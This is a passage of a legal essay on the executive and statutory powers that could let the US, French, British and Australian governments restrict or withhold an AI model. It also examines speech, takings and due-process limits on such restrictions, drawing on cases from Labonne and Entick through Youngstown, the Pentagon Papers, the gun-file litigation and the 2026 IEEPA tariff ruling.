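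In *Labonne* (1919), the Conseil d'État upheld the decree. It held that the head of state could set nationwide safety measures under his own powers, without delegation from parliament. Mayors and prefects could add stricter rules where local conditions required them. The judgment is very short and does not explain where the head of state's powers came from. The practical reason for national rules is that a driver might pass through a dozen towns in a day and could hardly obey different rules in each.

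*Labonne* is the strongest precedent in these countries for regulating a new private technology without a specific statute. Cars were dangerous and parliament had made no national rules for drivers, so the government created a permanent licensing system by decree. The power survived the 1958 change of constitution and now belongs to the prime minister.

The French executive's power to act without statute has limits. The decree controlled who could drive on public roads, but did not stop anyone from building or selling a car. The 1958 constitution also reserves the basic rules on civil liberties to parliament, and French courts protect the freedom to carry on a trade. In *Daudignac* (1951), the Conseil d'État ruled that the mayor of Montauban could not require street photographers to get a permit before working, though he could forbid them to work at certain times or places if they got in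 people's way.

The government must also show that a safety measure is no stricter than necessary. In *Benjamin* (1933), a mayor had banned a writer's public lecture because opponents threatened to disrupt it. The Conseil d'État annulled the ban because the mayor could have kept order with police. These cases suggest that a French government could use the *Labonne* power much more easily to set safety conditions for a product than to forbid its release.

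### Exceptional circumstances

French law gives the government a further power in a crisis. A 1905 statute entitled civil servants to see their personnel files before the government disciplined them. In September 1914, a few weeks into the First World War, the government suspended that right by decree. It later dismissed Heyriès, a civilian draughtsman working for the army, without showing him his file.

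In *Heyriès* (1918), the Conseil d'État upheld a decree that suspended a statute, which a decree cannot normally do. It reasoned that the president had a constitutional duty to see that the laws were carried out, and therefore had to keep public services running in wartime. In 1919 it applied similar reasoning to private businesses. In a case brought by two women named Dol and Laurent, it upheld orders by the naval commander at Toulon that forbade bar owners to serve prostitutes, whom he suspected of passing on military secrets.

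The doctrine became important again in May 2024, when riots broke out in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, over a plan to change who could vote in local elections. Several people died, buildings burned and armed groups blocked the roads. On May 14 the prime minister decided to block TikTok there because people were using it to spread calls for violence. He made the decision a day before the government declared a state of emergency, according to Simon Associés' *Lettre des Affaires Publiques* (2025). New Caledonia's post and telecommunications office helped impose the block, which lasted until May 29.

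No statute authorized France's block of TikTok. The country's 1955 law on states of emergency lets the interior minister shut down an online service that encourages or glorifies terrorism, but the government did not claim that TikTok did this. According to the Conseil d'État record of the case, the government relied only on exceptional circumstances in the first round of litigation. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, the Ligue des droits de l'homme (a human rights association) and three individuals asked the court to annul the blocking decision.

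The Conseil d'État's *Ligue des droits de l'homme, La Quadrature du Net et autres* (2025) accepted that the power existed. In exceptional circumstances, officials may urgently take any measure that the situation requires, if they cannot act under the ordinary rules and the measure is indispensable. The circumstances have to be very grave, such as a serious breakdown of public order or an immediate threat to the population's health. For a complete block of an online service, the court set three further conditions:

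- The block must be temporary.
- No technical means of dealing with the problem in a less restrictive way can be immediately available.
- The block may last only as long as the government needs to find such a means and put it in place.

The prime minister met some of these conditions. The riots were grave enough, TikTok's algorithms were spreading violent posts very quickly, and he had no other technical means available on the first day. The court therefore thought he could have ordered a short block while officials worked with the company on a milder measure, such as turning off certain features.

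But his order blocked the whole service for as long as the disorder continued, with no fixed end date, and did not make the block depend on whether a milder measure was possible. The court found this a disproportionate restriction on free expression and annulled the decision. Because the fault was in the order's terms, a better-drafted one might well have survived.

The Conseil d'État treated the 1955 law very differently from how the American approach would. Parliament had considered when the government could shut down an online service in an emergency, and had allowed it only for terrorism. Justice Jackson would probably have inferred from this that the legislature had refused any wider power. The Conseil d'État held that the prime minister could still go beyond the statute, provided that nothing in it or in the ordinary law would meet the need.

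Critics object that the executive is giving itself permission to break the law. heise online's *Without a law* points out that neither the government nor the judges found a basis for the block in ordinary law. La Quadrature du Net argued that the European Convention on Human Rights allows limits on expression only if the law provides for them. The court answered that its case law on exceptional circumstances was established well enough to be foreseeable, and so met this requirement. This is partly right, because European judges also treat settled case law as law. But a company that read every case since 1918 still could not tell which measures a government might take against it, since the doctrine allows any measure the circumstances require.

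Judicial review also came too late to help TikTok's users in New Caledonia. In May 2024 an urgent applications judge refused to suspend the block because the challengers had not shown that it harmed them immediately and concretely. The press and all other social networks were still available, according to the Conseil d'État's *TikTok in New Caledonia*. The Conseil d'État annulled the block on April 1, 2025, ten months after it had ended. The state had to pay each group of challengers 3,000 euros.

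### Britain: what remains of the Crown's powers

British lawyers use "prerogative" more narrowly than Locke did, to mean the Crown's legal powers that do not come from Parliament. Ministers now exercise most of these powers, such as making treaties and sending troops abroad. Parliament can limit or abolish any of them.

*Entick v Carrington* (1765) remains the starting point in the United Kingdom. In 1762 a secretary of state, Lord Halifax, sent four royal messengers to the house of John Entick, who wrote for a newspaper critical of the government. They broke open his locks and carried off his papers. Entick sued them for trespass, and a jury awarded him £300. The government argued that secretaries of state had issued similar warrants for decades and that it needed them to suppress dangerous writing. The judge, Lord Camden, found no statute or earlier judgment authorizing such warrants. "If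 it is law, it will be found in our books," he said. He added that the common law did not recognize an argument from state necessity.

A British minister who interferes with someone's property must show legal authority for it. In wartime, the royal prerogative can supply that authority. In 1942 the British army destroyed an oil company's installations in Burma to keep the advancing Japanese from using them. In *Burmah Oil* (1965), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that the Crown had this power but held that it must compensate the company. Parliament then passed a law cancelling the claim.

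Ministers lose a prerogative power, at least for as long as a statute covers the same subject. In 1916 the War Office took over De Keyser's Royal Hotel in London to house the headquarters staff of the Royal Flying Corps. The owners asked for compensation. An 1842 statute would have entitled them to it, but the government said it had used the prerogative and owed them nothing as of right. In 1920 the House of Lords ruled for the hotel, holding that once Parliament had set conditions for taking property for defence, ministers could not use the prerogative to avoid those conditions. The argument resembles the one that defeated Truman in *Youngstown*, but British judges accept it more easily because Parliament is supreme.

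The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations that lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them. In a modern emergency, a court applying *De Keyser* could well hold that ministers have to use this Act, with its time limits, instead of any older emergency power.

British courts have occasionally been more generous to ministers. In 1986 the home secretary offered to supply police forces with plastic bullets and CS tear gas, even if the local police authority objected. When the Northumbria authority challenged the offer, the Court of Appeal held in *Northumbria Police Authority* (1988) that a statute allowed it, and that the Crown also had a prerogative power to keep the peace. Lord Justice Nourse thought it did not matter that law books hardly mentioned such a power, because nobody had needed to argue about it.

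That is hard to reconcile with Lord Camden's insistence on the books, or with Lord Justice Diplock's remark in a 1964 tax case that it was "350 years and a civil war too late" for courts to broaden the prerogative. The judges could have decided *Northumbria* on the statute alone, so the case is not very strong support for a wide power to prevent disorder. It also concerned the home secretary giving equipment to the police, not ordering a private person to do anything.

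### May ministers do whatever the law does not forbid?

James Malone, an antique dealer, learned during his trial for handling stolen goods that the police had tapped his telephone. No statute authorized the tapping, but in *Malone v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1979), Sir Robert Megarry ruled that it was lawful. The Post Office had made the recordings from its own wires, so nobody had trespassed on Malone's property, and English law did not then recognize a general right to privacy. Megarry reasoned that in England everything is permitted except what is expressly forbidden, and he applied this principle to the police as well as to private citizens. He also said that telephone tapping badly needed legislation.

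Government lawyers had taken a similar view since at least 1945, when Sir Granville Ram, the government's chief drafter of bills, advised that ministers did not need a statute for everything they did. The Crown is a legal person, so on this view it can make contracts, set up committees and publish advice as a company can. Officials later called this the "Ram doctrine". In 2013 a House of Lords committee found the label misleading and advised the government to stop using it.

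Megarry's reasoning has since lost force. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for Malone in 1984 because English law did not define clearly enough when officials could tap a telephone, and Parliament passed an interception statute the next year. The broader objection is that citizens are free to do what the law does not forbid because they need no one's permission to live their lives, and that this reason does not apply to a government, which exists to serve the public and has far more power to harm people.

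But even if ministers have all the freedom of a private person, that freedom does not allow them to stop a release. A private person may ask a shop to stop selling fireworks, or refuse to shop there, but cannot order it to close. A minister relying on this freedom could likewise ask a developer to delay a product or decline to buy it. Forbidding the release requires a power that no private person has, and under *Entick* the minister must show a legal source for it.

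*R (Miller) v Secretary of State for Exiting the European Union* (2017) confirmed that the government cannot use a prerogative power to change people's rights at home. After the 2016 referendum, the government planned to give notice of withdrawal from the European Union under its prerogative power to make and end treaties. The Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to three that the government needed an act of Parliament, because leaving would remove rights that people held under British law. The majority relied in part on the rule from the *Case of Proclamations* that the king could not change the law by himself. Parliament passed the act within two months.

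A British minister can't ban a dangerous technology at home simply by signing a treaty on it. Courts can also usually review how ministers use prerogative powers, as the House of Lords decided in a 1984 case about GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. In that case, however, the judges accepted the government's claim that national security justified banning trade unions there without first consulting the staff.

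### Australia

Australia inherited the British prerogative, but its judges also enforce a written constitution, and they have been stricter. In 1950 the Australian Parliament passed an act that dissolved the Communist Party and let the government declare other organizations unlawful if it believed they threatened national security. The High Court struck the act down by six votes to one in the *Communist Party* case (1951). The constitution lets Parliament make laws for defence, but the court held that Parliament and the government could not bring a law within that power just by asserting that it concerned defence. Courts had to be able to check the claim. An Australian government could therefore lose even with a specific statute if its case depended only on its own opinion of the danger.

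*Williams v Commonwealth* (2012) went further than most British judges would. Ronald Williams challenged the Australian government's payments for a chaplain at his children's school in Queensland, which no statute authorized. The government argued that it could make contracts and spend money as any private person could, and the High Court rejected the argument by six votes to one. About a week later, Parliament passed a law to authorize this and hundreds of other spending programmes. Since an Australian government generally needs a statute even to pay a willing school chaplain, it will find it very hard to claim that it can silence a company without one.

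### The powers compared

None of these cases involved an AI model. The table's last column is an inference from how the courts treated other people and businesses, and it assumes that no statute supports the order.

| Source of power | Can it bind private firms? | Duration | Review by courts | Likely result for an order to withhold an AI model (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippine residual power | Doubtful. Directing a business in an emergency requires an act of Congress. | No fixed limit | For grave abuse of discretion. In *Manglapus* the Court asked only whether some facts supported the decision. | Probably unlawful, because *David* is closer than *Manglapus* |
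| French general police power | Yes, through national safety rules | Permanent | Courts ask whether the measure is necessary and proportionate. | Safety conditions on use might survive. A ban on release probably would not. |
| French exceptional circumstances | Yes, if the measure is indispensable | Temporary. A block of an online service may last only until a milder measure is ready. | Full review, though possibly months after the order ends | A short pause might survive in a grave and immediate crisis. An open-ended ban would fail. |
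| British prerogative | In war, usually with compensation. Ministers cannot use it to create new offences. | Until Parliament limits or replaces it | Courts decide whether the power exists and can usually review its use, but often defer on national security. | Probably unlawful in peacetime |
| British ministers' freedom to do what the law does not forbid | No | No fixed limit | Courts ask whether the minister interfered with anyone's rights. | Ministers could ask the developer to wait but could not compel it. |
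| Australian executive power | Very rarely. The government needs a statute even for most spending schemes. | Depends on the power claimed | Courts decide for themselves whether the facts bring the measure within the constitution. | Probably unlawful |

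## Speech and property rights that limit a restriction

A government with clear authority to restrict a technology can still lose in court if the restriction violates speech or property rights. In the United States, the First Amendment protects speech and the press against the president as well as Congress. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes and to follow a fair procedure when it deprives anyone of liberty or property.

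Speech claims are strongest against a prior restraint, a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication. Courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment after publication, partly because the public may never learn what the government suppressed.

### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1971 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* began printing parts of a classified study of how the United States made its decisions on Vietnam. The Nixon administration asked federal courts to stop them, but did not rely on any statute. In a brief that Justice Hugo Black quoted in the Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the administration based the president's authority on his power over foreign affairs and his command of the armed forces. It argued that a court should forbid publication whenever officials could show a threat of "grave and irreparable"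 injury to the public interest.

The Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three, four days after hearing the case. Its unsigned, three-paragraph opinion held that there is a heavy presumption against prior restraints and that the government had not overcome it. The six justices in the majority each wrote separately, for different reasons.

Black and William O. Douglas thought the government could never stop a newspaper from publishing news. Douglas, Byron White and Thurgood Marshall also relied on the fact that in 1917, while debating the Espionage Act, Congress had rejected a provision that would have let the president forbid the publication of defence information in wartime. Douglas noted that several sections of the espionage laws used the word "publish", but the section that came closest to covering the newspapers did not.

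Marshall wrote that it would be "utterly inconsistent with the concept of separation of powers" for a court to forbid conduct that Congress had declined to prohibit. He cited *Youngstown* and reasoned in much the same way, but he left open whether the president's own powers might support an injunction in another situation. White was confident that publication would do substantial damage, but he would not allow an injunction without guidance from Congress.

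The justices in the case did not agree on a single test for when the government may stop publication. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by White, said he could not find that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of legal risks for AI regulation, treats that phrase as the Court's own standard, though only two justices endorsed it. Justice William Brennan wanted proof that publication would inevitably and immediately cause something like the loss of a troopship at sea. He allowed that, even in peacetime, the government might be able to stop publication of information that would set off a nuclear holocaust.

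The three dissenters thought the Court had moved too quickly to consider the needs of the executive, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *New York Times Co. v. United States*. White warned the newspapers that the government could still prosecute them after publication, and that he might uphold a conviction on facts too weak to justify an injunction.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Eight years later the government could rely on a statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts the disclosure of information about nuclear weapons design and lets the government ask a court for an injunction. The restriction applies as soon as the information exists, even if a private person worked it out from public sources. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

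In early 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), and on March 9 Judge Robert Warren, sitting in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, temporarily barred publication. He replaced that order with a preliminary injunction later that month, holding that the government had met both the statute's requirements and Stewart's test. He considered the most important difference from the Pentagon Papers case to be that Congress had passed a law on the subject.

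Warren also weighed wrongly silencing the magazine, which would seriously infringe its rights, against wrongly allowing the article, which "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", as Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* quotes him. A judge considering an order against a dangerous AI model might reason the same way, because a release, unlike an injunction, can't be undone.

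The argument for secrecy soon became much weaker. According to a later opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the magazine asked Warren to reconsider, arguing that the article's three key concepts were already public. An investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union found technical reports on hydrogen bombs in a public library at Los Alamos, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The government reclassified the reports and closed the library. It also classified a letter in which government physicists had listed public sources for the supposed secret, but seven newspapers printed the letter.

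Another newspaper then published a separate letter about the bomb's design, and the government dropped the case. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days by then, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. No appeals court ruled on whether it was lawful.

*Progressive* is therefore weak precedent, because it is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge on facts that later looked doubtful. It does suggest that a specific statute can make a judge more willing to stop a publication. The government failed to keep the secret because others could work it out themselves. The weights of a frontier model might be easier to contain, at least while one company holds the only copies.

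### Encryption code

In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. A programmer needed a licence to post it on the internet, where foreigners could download it. Three people sued, and their cases depended partly on whether the software was in source code or object code. Programmers write and read source code, which a computer translates into object code that machines can run but people can hardly read.

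Philip Karn, an engineer, wanted to export a book on cryptography and a disk containing source code from it. The State Department allowed the book but required a licence for the disk. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington ruled for the government. He assumed that the code was speech, but held that the rules regulated it for what it could do, not for the ideas it expressed. The next year, after the Commerce Department had taken over regulating most encryption exports, an appeals court sent the case back without deciding the speech claim.

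Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, won at first. In 1999 the federal appeals court for the western states held by two votes to one that encryption source code, as cryptographers used it, was a form of expression and that the licensing rule was unconstitutional. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the case became moot, as the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) explains. The opinion is therefore not precedent, though lawyers still often cite it.

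Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use a score. But it told the trial judge to review the export rules under intermediate scrutiny, which requires a rule to substantially serve an important government interest. It did not decide whether the rules passed that test.

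The next year the Second Circuit considered a program that unlocked DVDs. The court treated both source code and object code as speech when one programmer shared them with another, but it upheld the law against distributing the program because the law targeted what the code did. *Karn* and the DVD case suggest that a programmer can lose a challenge to a restriction even after persuading a court that code is speech.

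### Files for printed guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files in 2012 that let people make working plastic guns or gun parts with a 3D printer. The next year the State Department warned that this might count as exporting weapons data without a licence. The company took the files down and later sued. *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, recounts that the trial judge refused to block the licensing rule and an appeals court agreed. In 2018 the department settled and approved the files for release. It later handed control over such exports to the Commerce Department, so the Texas court dismissed the remaining constitutional claims as moot.

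New Jersey had meanwhile made it a crime to give an unlicensed person digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed argued that all computer code is speech. In February 2026 the Third Circuit disagreed. It held that the First Amendment does not cover code that only performs a function, and that anyone claiming protection must show that the use of the code communicates ideas.

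The court rejected the comparison with a musical score because writing a score doesn't by itself make anything happen. Conduct also doesn't become speech merely because it can teach something. Otherwise, robbing a bank would be speech, since it shows people how to rob one. Judges must look at the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it conveys.

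The Third Circuit did not decide whether the gun files were speech. Defense Distributed's complaint listed file formats without explaining what the files did or expressed, and the company had turned down a chance to improve it. The court refused a rehearing in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". The justices had not yet agreed to take the case when Josh C wrote *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*.

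### Are model weights speech?

Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers use to train and run a model, but not its weights. Engineers write the algorithms in readable code, teach them in graduate courses and discuss them with one another. The weights are instructions to a machine, and nobody discusses their trillions of parameters one by one.

Mark and Scher support this by comparing weights to object code, which they say the court in *Bernstein* refused to protect. But that court expressed no opinion on object code, because nobody had given it evidence that people used object code to express anything. In the DVD case, the Second Circuit went further and treated object code as speech between programmers. The comparison therefore supports their claim less than they suggest.

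The Third Circuit's test gives them better support, because a developer seeking to publish weights would have to show what the weights communicate and to whom. The developer would have some evidence, since researchers download weights to study how models work and publish what they find. But most people download a model to use it. A court might well accept that publishing weights is partly speech and still uphold a restriction aimed at the model's abilities, as the Second Circuit did with the DVD program.

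### Are a model's outputs speech?

Mark and Scher doubt that courts will give speech rights to a model itself. Corporations have speech rights, but they are made up of people with rights of their own. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects what a person says with a model's help. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a campaign leaflet still intends to send a message, even if the wording surprises them.

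Readers also have First Amendment rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by mail from abroad. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, relies on that case to argue that people may have a right to read speech even when its author has no constitutional rights.

The law professor Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech because nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating through the text a model produces. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison reach a similar conclusion because the model lacks intention. They add that if the output isn't speech, users cannot claim a right to receive it.

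These objections are stronger when an AI agent works for hours without instructions than when a person asks for a letter, reads it and signs it. Mark and Scher concede that users may have less control as models become more capable. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida ruled in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. She was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive it.

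The purpose of an order may matter more than whether AI output is generally protected as speech. If the government told a developer to remove criticism of the president from a model's output, a court would probably treat the order as censorship whether or not it considered the model a speaker.

### Is running a model for customers speech?

If offering a hosted model counts as speech, Mark and Scher write, a licensing rule for it generally needs several safeguards:

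- Officials must follow clear standards.
- They must decide promptly.
- A court must be able to review a refusal.
- The government must carry the burden of justifying it.

A rule that regulates only the time, place or manner of speech, regardless of content, does not need these safeguards and faces intermediate scrutiny. A rule aimed at particular content must pass strict scrutiny, a harder test that requires a compelling interest and a restriction narrowly drawn to serve it. Tests of whether a model refuses to give instructions for a biological weapon could count as aimed at content, because officials would have to judge the text.

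Mark and Scher think such tests might still survive. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods such as conflict resolution, without proof of an imminent attack. They also acknowledge the serious objection that current models mostly produce text, so it is hard to test their conduct without also testing their speech, and that training a model to pass one test can change what it says about unrelated subjects.

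A government lawyer would argue that running a model is a commercial service. The Second Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment did not protect a program that told customers when to buy and sell, because its seller expected them to follow the signals mechanically. A model that operates a customer's computers is much like that program. But many customers use models to write and learn, and a rule against a tool for producing speech can violate the First Amendment. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' ink and paper.

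A court could therefore treat two restrictions on the same model differently. The government could more easily defend an order against a service that uses the model to break into computers than an order that stops everyone from using the model to write.

### Is publishing research speech?

Published research has the strongest claim to protection. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment plainly covers academic research on AI and probably also covers company research, perhaps less fully. If the government classified such research and then asked a court to stop its publication, it would have to justify a prior restraint. Mark and Scher doubt that predictions of future harm would justify one without hard evidence.

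The State Department's arms-export rules already restrict some technical publications. They require a licence before anyone gives controlled weapons data to a foreign person, even inside the United States, but exempt public-domain information and university research that scientists would ordinarily publish. A company that keeps its methods secret for commercial reasons would not qualify for the research exemption.

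The law firm Stagg wanted to use examples from published sources in talks about the export rules. It feared prosecution because the State Department had suggested that data released without official permission did not count as public. The firm challenged the lack of ordinary court review and a standard that let officials refuse a licence whenever they thought this "otherwise advisable". In *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020), the Second Circuit held that the rules did not cover what the firm planned to say, so its constitutional claim was moot.

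*Progressive*, *Bernstein* and the federal gun-file case also ended without a final ruling on the First Amendment question. Officials often back down before a court rules against them, which may help the developer in that case. But the next developer has to litigate the same question again, and the government can keep using a rule that no appeals court has approved.

### When a ban takes property

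Property rights are a weaker defence than speech rights. The government must pay when it takes possession of a business, even for a short time, but it usually owes nothing when it only restricts what the owner may do.

Two cases from the Second World War show the difference between seizing a business and ordering it to close. The government took over the Pewee Coal Company's mine in 1943 to prevent a strike, and in 1951 the Supreme Court made it compensate the company for losses during the takeover. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could serve the war effort. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Court held that the government owed the mine owners nothing because it had not occupied or used the mines.

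A release restriction looks much more like the gold-mine order, because the developer keeps its computers, staff and model but loses some or all of its sales. Courts usually apply a test from *Penn Central* (1978), a dispute over a proposed tower above a New York railway station. They consider how much money the owner loses, whether the rule upsets reasonable expectations the owner relied on when investing, and what kind of action the government has taken.

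Owners seldom win under this test, and winning is especially hard for sellers of goods. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court upheld a ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, including those people had lawfully acquired before the ban. The owners could still keep the objects, give them away or charge people to see them. The Court has required payment when a regulation removes all economic value from land, but it has said that people who own goods should expect new rules on selling them.

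A temporary ban is even less likely to require payment. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. An AI developer could reply that a frontier model, unlike land, may be out of date and lose value within months. This is a reasonable argument under the *Penn Central* test, though the government would answer that a company developing dangerous technology should expect regulation.

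The developer would have a much better claim if the government took the weights or published them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court recognized trade secrets as property and held that the government could owe compensation for disclosing a company's data after promising to keep it confidential. The government could therefore owe a great deal if it ordered a company to hand over a model for government use, but might owe nothing if it ordered the company to keep the model on its own servers.

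A company that thinks an order is unauthorized should ask a court to lift it before seeking compensation. Courts generally award compensation only when officials had authority for what they did, so arguing that the order was unauthorized can undermine a compensation claim.

### Notice and a hearing

The government usually has to tell a company what it plans to do, explain why, and let the company answer before an impartial decision maker. This protection applies only if the company has a legal claim to what it would lose. Someone who already holds a licence usually has such a claim, but someone who merely hopes for one does not. In 1971 the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might be at fault.

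Under the Court's general test, a judge considers the importance of the private interest, the risk of a mistake and the burden that more procedure would put on the government. Mark and Scher doubt that a developer has a protected interest in a model it has not yet built. The developer has a much stronger claim if the model is finished and it is already selling it under laws that require no licence.

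In an emergency the government may act first and hold the hearing later. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago officials destroy, without a prior hearing, poultry they thought was rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards if they were wrong. Mark and Scher reason that officials could likewise suspend an imminently dangerous model before hearing from its developer. This is probably right for a short suspension, but if the order continued for months, officials would find it much harder to explain why they still had no time for a hearing.

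The government must give reasons even when it acts on national security grounds. In 2012 President Obama used a foreign investment statute to order Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up its wind farm projects near a navy site in Oregon. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence against it and allowed it to respond before he decided. But the court would not review his judgment that the projects were a threat. A developer might therefore win the right to answer the government's evidence and still face the same order.

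## General statutes used where no specific one exists

The law that President Obama used against Ralls is part of the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Modern presidents usually act this way, reading an old, broad statute to cover something new. They seldom rely on inherent power alone, because *Youngstown* showed how easily that claim can fail. For example, President Trump's lawyers conceded that he had no inherent power to impose his worldwide tariffs in peacetime and relied only on a 1977 emergency law, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026).

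Presidents look for a statute to cite even when the most obvious one is unavailable. After the Defense Production Act lapsed in 1990, President George H. W. Bush copied parts of it into an executive order for the Gulf War, as Mehra recounts in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025). He still cited other statutes as well. A statute can also supply penalties that an order based on inherent power lacks, such as the prison term of up to 20 years for violating an order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977.

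### How courts read a broad statute

Until 2024, courts accepted a federal agency's reading of an ambiguous statute as long as it was reasonable, a rule known as *Chevron* deference after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still learn from the agency's experience.

*Loper Bright* does not require judges to read statutes narrowly. Congress can still leave a decision to an agency, and a judge then checks only whether the agency stayed within what Congress allowed. The ruling also matters less for a president's own orders, since courts had never clearly extended *Chevron* deference to presidents.

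The major questions doctrine is a bigger obstacle. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules did not let the education secretary cancel $430 billion of debt. It had already refused to read "safe and healthful working conditions" as authority for a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people. In both cases the text could be read broadly enough to cover the policy, but the Court doubted that Congress would grant so much power in such vague language.

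A rule issued under a broad statute can pass this test. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Court upheld a vaccine requirement for millions of healthcare workers. The government had issued it under a general power to set safety conditions for health facilities. The statute did not mention vaccines, but the government had long told those facilities how to control infection.

Whether an order about AI raises a major question probably depends on its scale. Stopping one company's model for two weeks would cost far less than the programmes in these cases. A permanent licensing system for every frontier model would affect a large part of the economy, and no earlier president has used a general statute to create one for software. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could run such a system. They are probably right, but a short emergency order is easier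 to defend.

### The tariff ruling

Trump based his 2025 tariffs on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that a president may use after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mostly from abroad. He declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then taxed imports from all trading partners. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent at one point.

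On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Trump's lawyers had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in a long list of powers. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a tariff is a tax, and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. The government could not name any statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. No president before Trump had interpreted IEEPA as authorizing tariffs in the law's almost 50 years.

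The six justices in the majority disagreed about whether they needed the major questions doctrine. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett applied it and found no clear authorization. Gorsuch thinks the doctrine protects Congress's lawmaking power by requiring Congress to grant such broad power clearly before a president can claim it. Barrett regards it as ordinary reading of a statute in context, and she objected that judges should not obstruct a power Congress has actually granted.

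Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought normal methods of interpretation were enough to decide the case. She counted 99 possible actions in IEEPA by combining its nine verbs with its eleven kinds of transaction. Because 98 of them do not raise money, she concluded that the remaining one, "regulate importation", did not either.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He argued that tariffs were a familiar way of regulating imports when Congress passed IEEPA. He also argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to national security or foreign policy, where Congress often grants broad powers on purpose. Roberts replied that emergency laws are not exempt from the doctrine, and that a foreign affairs exemption made little sense for tariffs because the power to impose them belongs to Congress alone.

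The ruling is of limited help to a software company. Roberts found no power to tax in IEEPA, but the statute expressly lets a president "prevent or prohibit" transactions. Kagan also accepted that a president could use it to set import quotas or require quarantines. A company challenging a ban would therefore do better to argue that its product falls outside the transactions the law covers.

The company also cannot count on the major questions doctrine. Only three justices applied it in the tariff case, and Kavanaugh and the other two dissenters would probably refuse to apply it to an order that the government could justify on national security grounds. But those dissenters have used the doctrine against domestic regulations, so their position could depend largely on whether they saw a ban on American software as a security measure or as regulation of the domestic market.

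### IEEPA and foreign customers

IEEPA covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. If an American company offers its model to a customer in Ohio, no such interest is obvious. The government could point to the developer's foreign investors or customers, and courts have read "any interest" broadly in sanctions cases. But relying on those ties would stretch a law about foreign threats to cover nearly every large American company.

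IEEPA applies more naturally to foreign users. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that American sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud-based services. It also describes a serious obstacle, the 1988 Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using IEEPA to restrict trade in information or "informational materials", such as publications, films and artworks. Congress broadened the amendment in 1994 to cover every format and means of transmission.

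Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok failed because of that exemption. In August 2020 he used IEEPA against the video app, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, and the Commerce Department moved to remove it from app stores and cut off its technical services. Judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the restrictions. They reasoned that users were exchanging videos and other informational materials, which the government could not restrict indirectly by banning the app. President Biden withdrew Trump's order in 2021, before an appeals court ruled.

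In 2024 Congress then passed a law that named TikTok and ByteDance and barred app stores from distributing the app unless ByteDance sold it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law against a First Amendment challenge in January 2025. The government still had to defend the ban's effect on speech, but it no longer had to show that a general statute authorized the ban.

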